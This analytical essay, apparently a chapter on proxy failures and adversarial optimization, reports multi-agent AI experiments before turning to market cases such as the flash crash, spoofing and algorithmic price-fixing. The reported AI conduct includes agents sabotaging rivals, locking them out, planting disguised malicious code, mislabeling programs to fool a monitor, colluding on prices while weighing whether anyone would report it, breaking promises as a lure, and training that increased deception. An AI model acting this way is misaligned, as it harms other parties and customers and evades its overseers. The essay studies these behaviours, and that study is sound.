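The agents didn't exploit each other's metrics either. Points are the whole goal in this game, so there is no gap between metric and goal. An agent gains by removing a rival because the rival can't pick apples while it is gone. One agent can therefore shoot another repeatedly without being its adversary under Manheim's later definition.

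Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and larger networks helped agents learn the harder strategy. Leibo and colleagues found the opposite in the game Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if both are nearby when one catches the prey. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, so larger networks led to more cooperation.

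### Three agents and one backend

Researchers still use Gathering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, uses it to test strategies written by language models. Unlike the apple pickers, agents built on language models can reason about why another agent is in their way.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave AI agents incompatible jobs. In each episode, Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of a service that users don't see), each in a different language. It didn't tell any of the copies about the others. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

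Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. They locked rivals out of the shared machine, stopped their programs and planted malicious code that appeared to come from somebody else.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to carry on.
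- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to resolve the conflict, such as standing down.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on at the end.

In the experiments, 98% of episodes with Mythos 5, one of the newer models, ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, but dozens with the two older models were left unresolved.

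In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent won by force before it reversed the lockout and made a truce. Anthropic notes that Mythos-class agents were often quick to shut others out before resolving anything. In many of the truces, the agents apologized in notes left with the code, cleaned up their malicious programs and asked a human to step in.

The agents' assignments stayed the same between the first collision and the first act of sabotage, but their explanation of the trouble changed. Each agent began unaware of the others and soon believed that someone was deliberately undoing its work. In the episodes where agents coordinated, they recognized that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, and then stopped escalating.

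This suggests that the belief in hostility drove much of the sabotage, but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic observed the agents' beliefs without varying them. An agent can also have a reason to lock out rivals it considers innocent, since only one language can win. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access while admitting that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". A better test would be to tell some agents at the start that the others had different instructions, tell the rest nothing, and compare the amount of sabotage.

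The conflict check depends on whether we look at the assignments or at what the users behind them probably wanted:

| How the episode ends | Assignments completed | Is the service usable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent locks out the others and finishes | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| The agents hold a contest and the winner finishes | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| The agents stop and ask a human | 0 of 3 | Probably, in Python |
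| The agents keep undoing one another's work | 0 of 3 | No |

If all that matters is completing assignments, a lockout is better than stopping to ask a human. An agent that considers only its own assignment has no reason to stop unless it expects to lose. The reasons to stop come from things the assignment leaves out, such as whether a user would want an agent to wreck a colleague's work. Anthropic makes a similar point about an agent told only to buy new shoes. Any reasonable shopper would know that size and price matter too.

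Anthropic suspects that agents settle more easily when they can foresee how others will react. It blames the worst spirals on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals. Yet one Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's automatic monitor would leave it alone. An agent can evidently predict what a rival's software will do without working out why the rival is there.

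That disguise is also a clear case of exploiting a metric, because the monitor used a program's label as a stand-in for whose program it was. A false label would not help against a monitor that shut programs down at random, or one that could tell whose they were.

Some of the peaceful episodes involved subtler exploitation. In several, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test how well the backend performed in each language and let the winner take over the code. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The losers conceded gracefully and gave up their assignments. Choosing the measure helped the Rust agent only because the others had agreed to be bound by it. Such an agreement fits Anthropic's definition of a truce, so an episode can end in a truce even if one agent exploited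 the others.

Anthropic set up the conflict in this experiment by giving the agents assignments that couldn't all succeed and enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. With fewer privileges, equally suspicious agents might have done little more than complain. The agents in each episode were also copies of one model, so we can't tell how a group of different models would behave. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the results don't show how common that behaviour is.

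### Collisions without hostility

Other experiments by Anthropic went badly without any sign of hostility. In one, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This is a joint proxy failure. Asking more often is a sensible way for one agent to get its jobs through, and it does serious damage only when all the agents do it. Competition for research grants is similar, except that making another request takes an agent almost no effort, so little discourages it.

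The agents' interests conflicted over who got through, but they could all have avoided most of the requests. None of them needed to predict what the others would do. They also didn't exploit one another's metrics, because frequent requests help an agent whatever the others are optimizing. If the system favoured whoever asked most often, the agents were exploiting the system's rule, much as Ana exploits her employer's leaderboard rather than anything about Ben.

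Copies of one model are especially prone to collide in this way because they tend to make the same choices at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents simultaneously on a programming project, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected simultaneously, which badly reduced their rewards.

The closest comparison with the fight over the backend is a project in which agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together, using a shared forum and code repository. With 80 agents, those built on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and those built on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were accepted, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of one another's files.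 Only agents built on Sonnet 5 got most of their changes accepted while working in the same files as others.

The two older models got in one another's way in both experiments, but Anthropic describes sabotage only in the one where the agents had incompatible assignments. That fits the idea that agents who get in one another's way become adversaries only if their interests conflict. But the agents building the game also knew about one another from the start and could talk on a forum, so we can't tell whether the common goal or the forum prevented sabotage.

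### Cartels and broken promises

Agents can also do harm by cooperating at someone else's expense. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit and all paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public board.

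As with the two firms that kept a truce by limiting output, each seller could gain briefly by undercutting the others, but they all did better if none of them undercut. Anthropic's agents anticipated that undercutting would start a price war. They weren't exploiting one another, but their customers lost out.

Anthropic attributes such collusion partly to how similar the agents are. Cartels are less reliable in Vending-Bench Arena, where different models compete. The competition comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and manages stock, prices and suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, several agents run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

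Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that wondered whether anyone would report it for colluding, decided to go ahead, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Opus 4.8 also often threatened a price war when a rival dropped below the agreed price, and in one message it warned that the rival would run out of money first. A threat makes sense only if the agent expects the rival to respond to it, so these messages are good evidence of anticipation.

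In the next round, in June 2026, two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, competed with each other and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. All three were in the same market and had the same incentive to collude, so the incentive alone can't explain which of them did. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind both other models.

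Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In one run, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal, and later considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization".

These results come from only five runs. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But it also tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email.

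In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke a pricing agreement it had proposed to Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Andon Labs notes that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting by a cent wins almost all the sales. Suppose there are 90 customers a day. At $2.15, the three machines would each sell 30 bottles and earn $19.50. At $2.14, Sol would sell all 90 and earn $57.60 until the others noticed. The agreement made undercutting much more profitable. If the three had been selling at $1.60, undercutting by a cent would have earned Sol only $8.10.

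Sol's rivals used its promise as a proxy for the price it would charge. If they had ignored promises, the proposal would have gained Sol nothing, and if they had known its real plan, they wouldn't have held at $2.15. So Sol exploited their trust much as the party with the secret side payment did in the three-party example. TechCrunch describes the proposal as a lure. If that is right, Sol was an adversary even by Manheim's later definition. If Sol made the offer sincerely and only then noticed the opportunity, this was closer to an ordinary defection. The reasoning the model wrote before making the offer could help settle whether it was sincere.

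TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but according to TechFeed that figure was the model's average in the single-player test. Sol's lead of about $400 over Opus 5 is too small to show that the broken promise caused its win.

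### How training affects honesty

The differences between the Claude models may partly come from their training. In the system card for Opus 4.8, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents. It found that this training inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8.

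Andon Labs then found no sign in Opus 4.8 of the deception and power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. It was also easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

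Anthropic attributes the weaker bargaining and the greater vulnerability to scams to the missing training. That is plausible, since knowing how people cheat helps with both cheating and avoiding being cheated. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and the two models may differ in other ways. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 did much better when it reasoned less, probably because it less often ran out of room to remember earlier events. So the missing training probably doesn't explain all of the drop in profits.

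A more basic objection is that the agents may just be playing a game. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a forum post about the system card, points out that Vending-Bench is obviously a test, and compares lying to a simulated supplier with lying to another player in the board game Diplomacy. Andon Labs agrees that its agents often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5, for instance, considered not paying money it owed because the customers weren't real. The Arena can therefore show that a model can break an agreement and sees the advantage of doing so, but it's much weaker evidence that the model would break an agreement with a real business.

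In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of competitive training more directly by comparing models before and after it. They used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who gave their thoughts and picked a favourite.

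The simpler training method keeps the message most of the audience preferred and trains the model to produce more like it. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful throughout. Another AI model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false claims about products and for disinformation.

These are the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means that the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

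| Task | Model | Win rate of the trained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

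The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is by combining results from different methods and models. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the simpler method and the rise from text feedback. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populist rhetoric.

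Some of the increases are also tiny. El and Zou tested about 1,000 messages per task, so the rise for Llama in sales is about three extra messages. Their three checks of the same untrained model differed by more than that. The result is much stronger for Qwen on social media, where deceptive messages rose from about 17 to 49. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell, so a model can win without becoming less honest.

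The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described by facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. Populist rhetoric and false claims about products still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

Only one message can win each choice, so the competitors' interests conflict, but they have little to gain if they all train at once. When models trained by the two methods competed in sales, those trained with text feedback won only 50.2% of the time on average, yet both methods had increased false claims. As in the newspaper example, the competition harms the audience and leaves the rivals almost level.

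The models didn't learn to anticipate their rivals, because in training each message competed only with another attempt by the same model. Text feedback did teach them to anticipate the audience. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention a watch case's material, while the one trained with text feedback said it was silicone, a material the product description never mentions. That claim would gain nothing if customers chose at random or already knew the facts, so any sales it wins come from exploiting their reliance on the pitch, not from one seller exploiting the other.

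El and Zou didn't test whether the false claims won the audience over. Real people did prefer the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them 520 times out of 925, but they were only saying which description would make them more likely to buy. Customers can check a claim or return a watch case that isn't silicone. El and Zou suggest training models on feedback from real people, who might punish fabrication enough to make it a losing strategy.

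## Diagnosing disputed market cases

In a real market, an investigator has only prices, orders and sometimes a court file, and this evidence can seem to fit an accident, ordinary rivalry or an attack equally well.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went on Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on how flies develop. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) recalls in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he suspected a graduate student's joke. But both sellers were large and had thousands of ratings, and the next day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

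Eisen worked out the pricing pattern by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they grew by about 27% a day. At that rate, a book goes from $135 to $23.7 million in about 51 days.

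The large markup made prices rise quickly, but a much smaller one would also have made them rise. Because profnath undercut by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% makes the product of the two sellers' price multipliers exceed 1. With a smaller markup, both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero.

Profnath's rule is easy to understand, since the slightly cheaper seller should get the sale. Bordeebook's rule is odder, but Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook didn't have the book and was counting on its better ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy a copy elsewhere, so it needed a margin over the other seller's price. If that is right, each seller was using the other's price as a proxy, profnath for what customers would pay and bordeebook for its own costs.

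The sellers were rivals, but neither gained anything from the other's failure. Neither was going to sell a book at $23 million, and if bordeebook planned to buy its copy from profnath, any sale it made would also have given profnath a sale. Each seller kept its multiplier unchanged for a week while the prices climbed by millions, which suggests that neither was looking ahead. Neither rule depended on exploiting the other seller's metric, because undercutting works if customers like low prices and charging more works if some customers will pay for a good reputation.

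Manheim cites the case under accidental steering, which seems right, but he attaches it to his model of a catastrophic threshold, in which nothing goes wrong until the total passes a limit. Here the prices were climbing toward the millions from the first round, and the only threshold that mattered was whether the product of the two multipliers exceeded 1.

Eisen and the people he talked to also started thinking about how to exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to five significant digits. Manheim notes that two commenters on the post, "Max" and "Vincent DeBacco", suggested ways to get discounts from such bots. Suppose a bot always charges slightly less than the cheapest other copy. A buyer could list a nonexistent copy for $10, wait for the bot to lower its price to $9.98, buy the bot's copy and delete the listing. This would clearly be exploitation, because the buyer predicts the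 bot's response and gains what the seller loses, and both depend on the bot using listed prices as evidence of value.

The bot's code would be the same whether or not anyone attacked it, so an investigator can't tell from its bad design alone whether there was an attack. In Eisen's case, the two multipliers account for the whole rise without a third party. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's.

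### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain it. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report that shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account later that year, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without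 regard to price or time".

The program in effect used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. That works if the contracts end up with buyers who want to keep them. But some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells constantly and avoids holding much. When they pass contracts around among themselves, volume rises even though no new buyers have entered the market.

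In a simplified example, other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute. The program starts by selling 9% of that, or 900. If each of those contracts changes hands five more times within the minute, total volume rises to 15,400, so the program sells 1,386 in the next minute. It keeps speeding up until it is selling nearly 2,000 a minute, more than twice its original rate. With eleven or more resales per contract, the rate would never stop rising because, as with the booksellers, the multiplier would be more than 1. Here the multiplier is 9% times the number of trades per contract, counting the program's own sale.

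The joint report describes heavy trading with little net buying. In 14 seconds just before the low point, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what had been available at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilized and began to recover.

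Kirilenko and colleagues checked whether the high-frequency traders turned against the seller, using records that showed which account was behind every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts from their behaviour on the earlier days, when these accounts made up about 34% of trading volume. Their share fell to about 29% on the day of the crash.

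The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. While prices were falling, longer-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought, so the high-frequency traders couldn't have absorbed the sale without behaving very differently from usual. Their second-by-second pattern of buying and selling as prices moved didn't change significantly during the fall, but the pattern did change for the slower traders that Kirilenko and colleagues call market makers.

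This is good evidence against a sudden switch to predatory trading, but it doesn't show that the usual strategy was harmless. Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had built up earlier, and the price fell further. Selling that does little harm on a normal day can do a lot when there are almost no buyers.

High-frequency traders anticipate short-term price changes. On the days before the crash, they made 58% of the aggressive purchases just before the lowest selling price rose, compared with 34% of aggressive purchases overall. This suggests that they were "sniping", or buying from slower traders who hadn't yet updated their prices. Sniping hurts the slower trader but doesn't depend on that trader's metric, since it would work even better against somebody who set prices at random.

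On the official account, then, the crash was accidental steering. The fund company's program didn't allow for traders who would resell its contracts within seconds, and those traders could not know how much more it would sell. The two sides had conflicting interests in every trade, but the account doesn't require that anyone wanted a crash.

### The trader who faked his orders

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from west London, with fraud, price manipulation and spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders you plan to cancel. It works because everyone can see the order book, the list of offers waiting to be accepted. Many offers to sell suggest that the price is about to fall, and some traders act on that.

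The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes a typical sequence. Sarao sold contracts at the normal price and then placed large fake orders to sell. If other traders reacted and the price dipped, he bought the contracts back at the lower price and kept the difference. The agreement attributes his profits to these methods:

| Method | How Sarao avoided actually trading | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
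| Layering | A program kept a block of orders at a fixed distance from the market price | $9.67 million |
| Back of queue | A program added one contract to an order whenever somebody joined the queue behind it | $1.32 million |
| 2,000-contract orders | Sarao cancelled most of them by hand within two seconds | $1.88 million |

The back-of-queue program is especially hard to explain as innocent trading. Exchanges fill orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis, and enlarging an order sends it to the back of the queue. A trader who wanted to sell would have no reason to give up their place every time somebody else joined.

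Sarao's case meets all three checks. He gained what the traders on the other side lost, and he admitted that he placed the orders to make others react. The fake orders would have been useless if those traders had ignored the order book or known which orders were real. Manheim classifies spoofing as false evidence and distinguishes it from using real trades to set off a price movement that fools others. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a fake order is a real offer until the trader cancels it, and other traders occasionally accepted one of Sarao's.

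Whether Sarao caused the crash is a separate question. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he ran the layering program for more than four hours on 6 May 2010. Its orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell offers. In a settlement, he admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. The CFTC connects this imbalance to the loss of buyers that preceded the crash.

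Sarao cancelled the layered orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about two minutes before the steepest fall began, which makes it harder to blame the orders for that fall. They could still have helped drive buyers away beforehand, so the timing doesn't clear him. But his admission is weak evidence on whether they did, because he knew what he had done but had no special knowledge of how the rest of the market responded.

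Aldrich and colleagues tested the connection using millisecond data from the E-mini order book. They found that imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao's layered orders sat, had little or no relationship with later price changes. They concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he couldn't have foreseen it even if they had. They found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. But they concede that nobody can rule out that some trading programs were watching those distant orders and left the market because of them.

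Even if distant orders barely affect prices, Sarao could still make $9.67 million from them. He switched on the layering program about 3,650 times, so he made roughly $2,650 each time. The smallest possible price change, called a tick, is worth $12.50 per contract, so he needed to gain only one tick on about 210 contracts each time. The E-mini fell by nearly 5% in the crash, which is around 200 ticks, so a price effect large enough to explain his profits could still be far too small to explain the crash.

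So a fraud and an accident probably overlapped that day. Even if the CFTC is right that the fraud contributed to the crash, nothing in the plea agreement suggests that Sarao was trying to cause one. He was an adversary of the traders he fooled, and at most an accidental contributor to everyone else's losses.

Press coverage tended to merge the two. When a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in January 2020, Bloomberg News ran the headline *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing*, although the article says only that his trades may have contributed to the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports the judge's remark that the case had at first seemed to involve a criminal mastermind, but Sarao turned out to be living at his parents' home, in a bedroom with stuffed animals.

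The law didn't require prosecutors to settle what caused the crash. Congress didn't specifically ban spoofing until July 2010, two months after the crash, and the spoofing charge Sarao admitted concerns orders from March 2014. His conduct on the day of the crash came under a broader charge of wire fraud.

The ban defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* explains that the CFTC must show intent beyond recklessness. In *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the CFTC refused to require that the trader also meant to manipulate the market. The test is therefore narrower than the anticipation check. It depends on what traders planned to do with their own orders, so a trader can violate the ban without moving the price.

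### High prices without a fight

Anyone could see that something had gone wrong with a $23 million textbook or a one-cent share. It is much harder to notice when software raises fuel prices or rents somewhat. The sellers may also profit from the higher prices, so they have no reason to complain.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates sellers that set prices with Q-learning. In this simple form of trial and error, a program tries actions at random and gradually favours those that have led to higher rewards. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

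The researchers measured profits on a scale where 0% is what the sellers would earn under normal competition and 100% is what a perfect cartel would earn. Two sellers typically ended up between 70% and 90%. In the main setting, three sellers reached 64% and four reached 56%.

To find out what was keeping prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both programs raised their prices back up. Firms behave this way when they keep prices high by threatening a price war. But a Q-learning program only learns which prices have been profitable after which earlier prices, without predicting what its rival will do. An investigator who found no forecast of the rival in the code could therefore wrongly conclude that the programs weren't responding to each other.

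The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to converge. At one price change a minute, that would take more than a year and a half, and the market would have to stay the same throughout. Real sellers might train their software in a simulation first, but it would then compete with rivals it hadn't trained against.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, showed that prices can rise even if the programs ignore each other. Their simulated sellers ran price experiments to learn how their own price affected their sales, and left the rival's price out of the calculation. Prices ended up near the competitive level when the sales data were noisy. When the data were clear, the programs tended to raise and lower their prices at the same times, and prices ended up higher, sometimes as high as a monopolist would set them.

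A small invented example shows why. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. If they understand this and compete, each charges $3.33 and earns about $22. Now suppose their price experiments happen to coincide, so whenever one seller tries charging $1 more, the other does too. Each then loses only 1 sale instead of 2. Both conclude that customers don't mind high prices very much, and they settle on $5, the price a cartel would charge, and earn $25 each.

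Nothing enforces this arrangement. If one seller cut its price to $3.75 while the other stayed at $5, it would earn about $28. Misleading data keep it from doing so, whereas Calvano's sellers keep their prices high because they have learned that undercutting is unprofitable. An outside observer would see two sellers charging high prices in both cases. A one-off price cut should reveal the difference, because Calvano's sellers retaliate and a program that ignores its rivals should not.

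*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence from a real market. It studied German fuel stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in measures such as how often a station changed its prices. Stations that choose to buy software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

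Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but not at those with no local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28% if both adopted it and didn't rise if only one did.

The results suggest that the software weakened competition. If it had only been better at judging what drivers would pay, it should have helped the stations without competitors too. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. The results don't show whether the programs had learned to retaliate, as in Calvano's simulations, or whether their prices had drifted upwards together, as in Hansen's.

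The stations' interests conflicted in part, since each wanted the other's customers, but both gained from higher margins while drivers lost. This is market power, as in Enron's case, rather than exploitation of the drivers' metric, because a driver who knows exactly what a litre of fuel is worth still has to buy it somewhere nearby. Market power doesn't require an adversary in Manheim's sense. An investigator who looks only for sellers fighting one another will miss the harm to drivers.

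### Where the law draws its line

Competition law also has trouble with sellers who charge similar prices without having agreed to. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Similar prices alone don't prove an agreement, because sellers can see one another's prices and react to them independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint describing only parallel conduct isn't enough for a case to proceed. Plaintiffs need something more, such as evidence that the companies communicated, or behaviour that would make no sense without an agreement.

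EU law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation. But it lets a company adapt intelligently to its rivals' behavior. If the Claude agents that agreed on minimum prices in a private channel had been companies, they would have faced legal trouble under either system. Calvano's programs reached a similar result without an identifiable agreement.

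The largest US case so far, against the Texas software company RealPage, avoided this difficulty because the landlords who used its software were sharing data. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said the software, which recommends rents, drew on confidential data from competing landlords, which let them compete less and charge more. The National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* adds that the software had features designed to limit rent cuts, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information. Hansen's programs had no such arrangements. If the allegations are right, the landlords weren't independent optimizers.

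RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025 (Rico, 2025), and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. The law firm Reed Smith says RealPage must also redesign some features, accept a monitor and help the government with its case against property managers.

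One of those landlords, LivCor, settled soon afterwards. The *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) was filed in June, and Mealey's reported on 1 July that the judge had issued it. The judgment states that it involves no finding or admission of wrongdoing, so these settlements don't establish that the landlords had an agreement or that the software raised rents. Lawyers also disagree about how much will change. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* calls the federal case "much ado about nothing" and tells landlords they can carry on mostly as before.

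Some states have gone further. A New York law in force since December 2025 bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that pools data from several owners. Recklessness is enough to violate this law, although it isn't enough for spoofing. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It bans using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and pressuring others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes such cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

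The European Commission has mostly applied existing law. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn that a company can't avoid liability by saying an algorithm set its prices. Under the guidelines, a company can generally feed public data into its own pricing software, but competitors who pool sensitive data in a shared pricing tool may be colluding.

These rules mostly focus on links between sellers, such as a shared program, shared data or a message. They would probably catch a landlord cartel run through common software. They are much less likely to catch two fuel stations whose separate programs have each learned from public prices that undercutting doesn't pay, even if drivers pay just as much.

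## Choosing a remedy that fits the diagnosis

Diagnosing a failure is worth the effort only if the result changes what to do about it. In the three-party example, the diagnosis changes how useful most remedies are.

Publishing the threshold and a running total helps the blind parties, who picked 4 because they couldn't see the limit. Suppose they choose in turn and each sees the total so far. If the first two pick 3, the third earns 3 by stopping at 9 and only 2 by going over. The second party can foresee this and be sure of earning 3 by picking 3 itself. Only the first party still faces a risk, because the second might gamble on 4.

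If informed rivals are stuck at 4 each, they learn nothing from a published total of 12. None of them gains by moving alone, and two moving together can't both gain. The two would have to drop to 2 and 3 to save the resource, and the one at 2 would earn the same as before. All three need to move together, which takes an agreement they trust.

A party that gains from the collapse may find the published figures useful. If the others hold at 3, it can tell from the running total that 4 will cause a collapse and 3 won't. The others need to know about the side payment, which a running total doesn't reveal.

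An enforced cap of 3 prevents the collapse in all three cases, but the enforcement it needs depends on the parties' incentives. If everyone else complies, an ordinary party would lose by secretly taking 4, while the party with the side payment would gain 4 by doing the same. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine must be above 8 to deter that party. The cap is also wasteful if the regulator underestimates the threshold. If the resource could bear a total of 12, each party would give up 1 for nothing.

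### Optimizing less hard

A party can also optimize its own metric less aggressively, as a quantilizer does by ranking its options on the metric and picking at random from the top fraction instead of taking the highest-ranked one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. Suppose one option in 1,000 is disastrous. Even if every disastrous option ranks in the top tenth, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth has only a 1% chance of choosing one. A party that always takes the top option might choose one every time.

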